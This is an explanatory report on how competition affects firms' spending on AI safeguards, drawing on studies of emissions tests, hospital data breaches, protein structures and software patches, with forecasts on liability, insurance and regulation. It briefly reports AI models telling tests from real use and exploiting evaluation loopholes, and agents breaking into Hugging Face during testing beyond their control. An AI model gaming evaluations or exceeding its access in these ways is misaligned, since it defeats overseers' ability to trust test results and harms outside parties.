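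They first predicted how many citations each structure would earn, using only facts that scientists knew before starting work on it. Structures with high predicted citations were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those with low ones. Scientists finished the structures with high predicted citations more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

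Important proteins might also be harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore made the same comparison among publicly funded groups whose job is to solve many structures and who care less about publishing first. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but less steeply. If important proteins were equally difficult for both kinds of team, the difference between the two declines implies that competition lowered the quality of the most important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

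A survey experiment supports this interpretation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, by a simple index. They may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or may have planned to do the same checks more hastily. If executives answer similarly, asking them whether their company tests its AI will miss most of the effect of hurry, but asking how long the testing takes might reveal it.

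Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. The scientists who hurried did not have to pay for this repeated work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Faster security patches

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, the vendor writes a patch. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, found that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average. Customers could compare vendors of similar products and punish the slow ones. A second effect brought patches forward by 24 days. When several vendors share a flaw, the first patch reveals it to attackers, so the other vendors have reason to hurry.

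*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the study, separates the effect of competition from the effect of another vendor revealing the flaw. It uses the fact that some vendors that shared a flaw sold in the same market, while others sold in different ones. A vendor in a different market can reveal the flaw but can't take customers. A remaining difficulty is that a flaw shared by many vendors may get more publicity, which could make all of them patch faster even without competition.

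The study also measures an unusual kind of safety, because releasing a patch sooner is usually safer. Testing an AI agent for three months delays its launch, so the result doesn't suggest that competition would make a company test for longer. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models both testing before launch and patching afterwards. With a competitor in the market, the firm that offers customers more value launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. This agrees with the prediction that competitive pressure reduces testing before launch more than it reduces protection afterwards.

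*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo 2017) found nearly the opposite result for web browser patches. Across 586 flaws patched between 2007 and 2016, vendors patched faster when fewer firms dominated the market, although this benefit shrank when one firm became too dominant. Browsers are free, and in Jo's model vendors divide a fixed number of users according to how secure their products are. With n equal firms and no loyal users, each firm's security is proportional to √(n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.4 for five, so each of five firms invests 20 percent less than each of two. Because Jo studied one market, concentration changed mainly over time, and so did the way companies built and updated browsers. The two studies therefore leave some doubt about whether competition generally speeds up patches.

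### Who sees the harm and who bears it

Competition gives firms a reason to provide what people notice and want. It should improve safety when the people who choose between firms can tell which is safer, would suffer the harm themselves, and find out soon enough to act on it. The table applies these conditions to each case.

| Case | Whose choice matters | Can they judge safety? | Do they bear the harm? | How soon it costs the firm | Safety under more pressure |
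|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers | They see only whether they passed | Hardly at all | Rarely, unless the state catches the cheating | Lower |
| Hospital data | Patients | No | Yes | Often months or years later | Perhaps lower |
| Workplace injuries | Investors | Partly | Only through later costs | Usually after the profit report | Lower |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Yes, after publication | Some do, when they need a better structure | Rarely | Lower |
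| Security patches | Software customers | Yes, by comparing release dates | Yes | Potentially within days | Higher |
| Browser patches | Users of free software | With difficulty | Yes | Potentially within days | Lower |

Visibility alone isn't enough, because a team that publishes a protein structure first keeps the credit even if anyone can see that the structure is poor. Suffering the harm alone isn't enough either, because patients can't avoid a risk they don't know about. Software patches meet all three conditions. Browser patches nearly do, but few people compare patch dates when they choose a free browser, which may explain the different result.

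These conditions fit the studies partly because they were chosen with the results in mind. Only one case shows a clear improvement, and no study changed the speed of feedback while keeping everything else the same. The Chilean study is the best separate test because drivers, companies and rivals were the same for both kinds of inspection. Competition made both kinds more lenient, but leniency led to measurable harm only in the inspections that protected other people. The conditions also match the economic models, in which competition increases safeguard spending only if customers learn about failures and can leave.

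### How far the results carry over to AI

AI systems differ from one another more than the cars or hospitals in these studies do, and even a single AI support agent carries several kinds of risk. Customers notice if the agent can't answer a question, but they don't know how many accounts it can access. Competition could lead a company to improve the agent's answers while neglecting its access limits, much as hospitals may favour what patients notice over data protection.

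Some safety failures also take much longer to notice than others. Gaynor and colleagues describe how 20,000 patient records from Stanford Hospital stayed online for almost a year. A company that monitors its AI agent could notice a wave of wrong refunds within hours, but a hiring tool might reject good candidates for years before anyone saw a pattern. Monitoring can help a company find failures sooner without informing its customers, whose choices create competition on safety.

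Standards and liability are less settled for AI than they were in most of these industries. In 2010, New York's garages each faced exact rules and at least one state audit, and some apparently still cheated. AI deployers often choose their own tests, and courts have decided few cases about who pays when AI causes harm. In this respect, the older studies may understate how much competition would weaken AI safeguards.

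AI also changes faster than car inspections do, so an early lead may disappear when a better model comes out. A deployer therefore has less to gain from hurrying than a biologist who keeps the credit for being first. But this speed also makes it more dangerous to launch now and repair later if attacks arrive before repairs. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. One security researcher saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. Even if competition makes vendors release patches sooner, customers stay exposed until the companies using the software install them.

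| AI use | Closest comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audits that employers buy for their hiring tools | Emissions tests | Rejected candidates can sue, which may make employers want an honest audit |
| Support agents with access to customer data | Hospital data | Attackers may find weaknesses faster |
| AI that sets the pace of work to meet a profit target | Workplace injuries | Software can change the pace at every site at once |
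| Reports and research written with AI against a deadline | Protein structures | A client can demand a refund |
| AI features in software that businesses buy | Security patches | AI faults can be harder to reproduce and repair |

Bias audits resemble emissions tests especially closely, because the employer chooses and pays the auditor, wants a good result and is not the one discriminated against. An auditor with many competitors would have good reason to be lenient. Driverless taxis are not much like any of these cases, since their crashes are public and a regulator can stop the whole business.

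The comparison with hospitals applies to more AI safeguards than the other comparisons, because customers can rarely see access limits, isolation or monitoring. But it rests on the weakest of these studies. Researchers could improve on that study by following the same hospitals before and after a rival opened or merged, and by counting breaches per hospital instead of per city.

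## A forecast of where firms will underinvest

Nobody has tracked spending on an AI system's safeguards from the first budget to the response after an incident, so each step of this forecast rests on separate findings, some much better supported than others.

### How spending changes over a system's life

The best-supported reason to expect too little protection before launch is what firms lose by delaying. In the economic models, firms in a hurry cut testing and staged releases first, and structural biologists who competed to publish first finished sooner and did worse work. The evidence is moderate, since firms in the EU experiment responded to their rivals but nobody asked them how long they would spend on testing.

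Optimism about risk would also shrink the safeguard budget, but the evidence that executives underestimate risk is weak. Overprecision is much better documented, but its link to smaller safeguard budgets is based only on a calculation, and no study has tested it.

Testing may also be getting less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company that tests an agent for three months may therefore learn less than it would have a few years ago.

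After launch, the executive who chose the system will probably wait too long to pause it. The evidence for this is moderate at best. In some experiments but not others, people persisted with a decision more when they were responsible for it, and none involved a live AI system. Cruise's leaders kept their fleet on the road after the crash, but that is only one case.

Executives can also pause a system too late without being biased. Suppose a support agent gives bad advice that costs customers $80,000 a week and the company $20,000 a week in complaints. Pausing the agent would cost $50,000 a week in lost service. An executive who counts only the company's losses will keep the agent running, because pausing it costs the company $30,000 a week more than the bad advice does. An executive who also counts the customers' losses would pause it at once, because the bad advice costs $100,000 a week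 in total. An error limit set before launch would reduce escalation, but it would protect these customers only if the company included their losses when it chose the limit.

After an incident, spending on safeguards will probably rise, mostly to prevent the same failure from happening again. Amazon, for example, began requiring a second reviewer for changes like the one that caused its outage. The evidence for this prediction is weak because there is no good comparison of safeguard budgets before and after an incident, and managers don't all react to recent results in the same way. US managers overreact to their latest sales figures, while Italian managers underreact.

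A company that sensibly fixes the fault behind an incident may still neglect its other risks. Suppose a company faces two kinds of failure, data leaks and bad advice, and each follows the risk curve in the earlier spending model. The private optimum is to spend $347,000 on each. After a leak, executives double their estimate of that risk and halve their estimate of the other, so they spend $520,000 on leaks and $173,000 on advice. The total budget is still optimal, but splitting it this way raises the company's expected costs by about $125,000 a year.

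### Which safeguards and which firms

In the table, "very likely" means a probability of at least 85 percent that firms as a group spend less than the benchmark requires. "Likely" means at least 70 percent, "uncertain" means between 30 and 70 percent, and "unlikely" means at most 30 percent.

| Area | Below the private optimum? | Below the social optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own data and systems | Uncertain | Likely, by a small margin |
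| Customers who notice failures and can leave | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Customers who can't see the risk | Uncertain | Likely |
| Job applicants | Unlikely | Very likely |
| The public | Unlikely | Likely, unless a regulator can stop the business |
| Large regulated firms | Uncertain | Likely |
| Small unregulated firms | Uncertain | Very likely |
| Frequent, visible errors | Unlikely | Uncertain |
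| Rare or delayed harm | Likely | Very likely |

The differences depend mostly on how much of the harm a firm bears. Suppose a serious incident does $10 million of harm in every case, so the social optimum in the spending model is $520,000 a year. A firm might bear 90 percent of the harm if an agent deletes the firm's own records, and it would spend $494,000 a year to prevent that. If the firm bears half the harm from an agent leaking customer data, it would spend $347,000. If it bears 15 percent of the harm from a hiring tool rejecting good candidates, it would spend $46,000. If delay also doubled the effective price of safeguards, the budget for the hiring tool would fall to zero.

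Firms have good reason to protect their own data and systems, so the main question is whether they buy the right safeguards. Few executives in EY's survey could match controls to risks, and Australian supervisors found that large financial firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. Some firms will therefore choose safeguards that don't best serve their own interests, even with a generous budget.

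Customers get better protection against failures they can see. They can't see access limits or isolation, so competition won't do much to encourage these safeguards. It shouldn't do much to discourage them either, because they cost little compared with a long delay.

Job applicants are in the weakest position because they aren't the employer's customers, they seldom learn why they were rejected, and the employer chooses the auditor. An employer can spend almost nothing on protecting them and still be at its private optimum, so a forecast that uses only that benchmark would miss the underinvestment.

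Members of the public may have no dealings with the firm. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in this position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test and gained access to five customer datasets. Driverless taxis are an exception because a regulator can take them off the road, as Cruise and Waymo found.

Large regulated firms should do better than small unregulated ones because supervisors inspect them and they have more to lose, since a small firm can't lose more than it is worth. The forecast for small firms relies mainly on this reasoning, because there is little direct evidence about their safeguards. Large firms are still likely to neglect harm to consumers, as ASIC found, and to break their own rules when a project is urgent. Measured against firms' own declared standards, underinvestment is likely at large firms and hard to judge at small ones,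 many of which have no standard.

A company that sees wrong refunds every day can compare the losses with the cost of a refund limit, but it gets no such feedback on biased hiring or rare data leaks. Firms therefore have little incentive to run a bias test that delays the launch of a hiring tool, because the test protects people outside the firm and nobody may notice for years if the firm skips it.

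### Liability and regulation

New EU rules make firms pay for more, but not all, of the harm they cause. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised product liability directive into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for their financial losses. Most failures of a support agent cost customers money, so the directive gives companies little reason to prevent them, though it matters more for products that can injure someone.

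A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have covered more cases. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but parts of it have been delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show firms how to comply, and had published only one by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen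 Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and argues that this year's changes mainly provided more time. Because of the delay, employers in the EU can go another year without the safeguards the Act will require. Some will start early, but a firm that doesn't know the final standard has a reason to wait.

US states are filling part of the gap. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states were passing more AI rules despite a warning from President Trump, while Congress had stalled. States are also using older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint says OpenAI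 acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had disclosed only 27. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum, but the main threat to OpenAI is California's demand that it also give up any profits from the practices and change how it works.

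The case concerns a developer's tests, so a win for California wouldn't establish what a retailer owes its customers. California's claim about misleading promises is more relevant to deployers, since any of them can promise more safety than they deliver. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, and those suits are closer to a deployer's situation because they concern a product people already use.

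### Insurance

US insurers are starting to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, published the exclusions in July 2025. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, AIG and other large insurers had filed exclusions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

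The filings show what insurers may do, not how many customers have lost cover. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer who defends insurance disputes said insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions would cause confusion, and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

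Excluding AI from a firm's insurance can make the firm more careful. In the spending model, suppose insurance pays 80 percent of a $5 million loss and the premium doesn't depend on safeguards. The firm would bear $1 million and spend nothing on safeguards. If the insurer excluded AI, the firm would bear the full $5 million and spend $347,000. But the exclusion has this effect only if the firm knows about it and has $5 million to lose. A small contractor without cover may go bankrupt and leave the injured person unpaid.

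Insurers could do more by covering AI only at firms that use certain safeguards. They would then have a reason to check that monitoring and access limits exist, even at small firms that no regulator inspects. As of July, no insurer offered a replacement policy through the state-regulated market, so this is still mostly a possibility.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) simulated how insurance might affect the spread of AI. The researchers created 300 imaginary firms whose decisions came from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Over 300 simulated days, the firms chose whether to buy AI services from four vendors. An AI agent attempted office tasks such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and the researchers converted its failures into financial losses. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, matching the conditions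 in each pair.

By the end of the runs, 84 percent of the firms with access to insurance used AI, compared with 75 percent of those without it. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt in the market with insurance, compared with 4.3 in the market without it. The gap in adoption averaged between 26 and 30 percentage points over each run but was only 9 points at the end, so insurance mainly made firms adopt sooner.

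This is weak evidence about real companies. A language model given information about its firm's finances and its neighbours' choices may not behave like an executive, and three pairs of runs are very few. The simulated firms also couldn't choose how much to spend on safeguards, and the researchers held constant the tendency of insured firms to take less care, so the results can't show whether insurance weakens protection. They do suggest that this is worth finding out, because if insurance raised adoption from 75 to 84 percent and each adopter did the same harm to outsiders, total harm would rise by about 13 percent.

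### Executives' jobs and the fall in share prices

Most CEOs say they could lose their job over a failed AI effort, but this fear improves safeguards only if boards punish CEOs for harm as well as for disappointing returns. As of December 2026, bonuses still mostly reward financial results. A CEO who mainly wants protection from blame might prefer a signed policy to a working control, because the policy is easier to show to a board. A few prominent dismissals over harm to customers would probably change CEOs' behaviour more than another year of general worry about their jobs.

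Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. This could slow the race among firms deploying AI, since a board that doubts AI's returns has less reason to demand a launch this quarter. It could also tighten budgets, and in the study of earnings pressure, unusual cuts in discretionary spending were associated with more injuries. Firms will most likely test longer before launch but spend less on monitoring and human review afterwards. It is too early for evidence either way, and the fall may hardly affect a retailer that buys AI rather than building it.

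### Why the forecast may be too pessimistic

Firms could avoid much of this underinvestment by learning quickly, buying AI products with built-in safeguards, or adopting AI slowly enough to see other firms' mistakes first.

Adoption is slower than the headlines suggest. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify what large US companies told investors about AI in their annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent had AI deeply integrated into their business and another 10 percent used it in production with clear financial goals. Two thirds of these companies were in the technology sector. The paper also cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.8 percent of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, as of April 2026. That is far below the 69 percent in the international survey of executives, partly because the Census Bureau includes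 many very small businesses.

Slow adoption can be wise. Yu and colleagues cite economic research showing that when a new technology may prove dangerous, gradual adoption lets everyone learn about the danger while few are exposed. But low average adoption doesn't protect the customers of the firms that adopt first, some of which have millions of customers. The share of large companies using AI in production or at a deeper level also rose from 5 to 21 percent in three years.

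ASIC's review and Klarna's return to human agents suggest that some firms learn. Both examples fit the forecast for visible errors and regulated firms, but they don't show that firms learn about harm that nobody reports to them.

Small firms could benefit most from vendors' safeguards. A company with six employees is unlikely to test its own support agent with simulated attacks, but its vendor can do so once on behalf of thousands of customers. In Tsoy's model, a provider has more reason to invest in safety as its customer base grows. But a vendor can't decide which accounts each company should let the agent open, and a vendor's mistake may harm all its customers at once. If strong controls became the default in the main products, the forecast for small firms would be too pessimistic.

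The forecast of underinvestment is hardest to overturn for safeguards that protect job applicants. Experience, vendors and patience can all improve a hiring tool, but none of them makes an employer bear the loss when it wrongly rejects a good candidate.

### Predictions through the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement. No model or survey produced them.

| By 31 December 2028 | Probability | Source that would settle it |
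|---|---|---|
| 1. A US-listed company reports a new loss of at least $100 million and attributes it to the failure of an AI system it used | 70% | Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| 2. A firm agrees or is ordered to pay at least $50 million in the US for harm to outsiders from an AI system it bought from another company | 25% | Court records and company filings |
| 3. An insurer files a policy with a US state that covers liability for generative AI and requires named safeguards | 65% | State insurance filings |
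| 4. The AI Act's rules for hiring tools and similar high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, without another delay | 70% | The EU's Official Journal |
| 5. Fewer than 15 percent of the 391 employers in the New York study have a bias audit on their website | 80% | A repeat of the students' search |
| 6. Fewer than 25 percent of organisations report monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their AI agents | 65% | The next survey by EY and Oxford Economics |

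**A large loss to the firm itself.** Zillow's write-down in 2021 and GM's losses after the Cruise crash would probably have qualified, but a fall in the value of AI investments would not. Two such losses in about six years implies a 50 percent chance of another in just over two years. If wider use of AI doubles the rate, the chance over the same period rises to 75 percent. The estimate is slightly lower because a company may blame its loss on something other than AI. It would fall further if large companies stopped letting AI agents make payments or change live systems.

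**A large payment to outsiders.** Lawsuits are slow, many settlements are secret, insurers have seen few claims, and the firm can blame its vendor. The estimate excludes price-fixing cases, which concern a different kind of harm. It would rise to about 50 percent if a court allowed a large group of rejected job applicants or customers to take a deployer to trial together. If the first prediction comes true and this one does not, that would fit the forecast that firms have much more reason to protect themselves than to protect others.

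**Insurance that requires safeguards.** The exclusions create demand for replacement cover, and an insurer that covers AI will want to know how its customers control it. But insurers have few claims to base prices on, and they may sell cover only through specialist markets that don't file policies with the states. A single failure that hit many firms through the same vendor would lower the estimate, because insurers fear simultaneous losses.

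Another delay to the AI Act's timetable would need a new law, and the EU has only just finished amending the Act. The main threat to the timetable is that the standards are unfinished. If the Commission proposed a further postponement by the middle of 2027, the estimate would drop to about 25 percent.

**Bias audits in New York.** The students found audits at fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and publishing bad results is still risky for an employer. The number of audits will probably rise somewhat because more employers now use AI to screen candidates. The city could raise it further by fining several large employers, and it has more reason to do so since the State Comptroller criticised its enforcement.

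**Control of AI agents.** The figure for 2026 was 6 percent, and even four times that would be below the 25 percent threshold. The main reason for doubt is that the figure could pass 25 percent within a year if the largest vendors switched on monitoring and recovery by default. The prediction is void if EY and Oxford Economics don't repeat the question.
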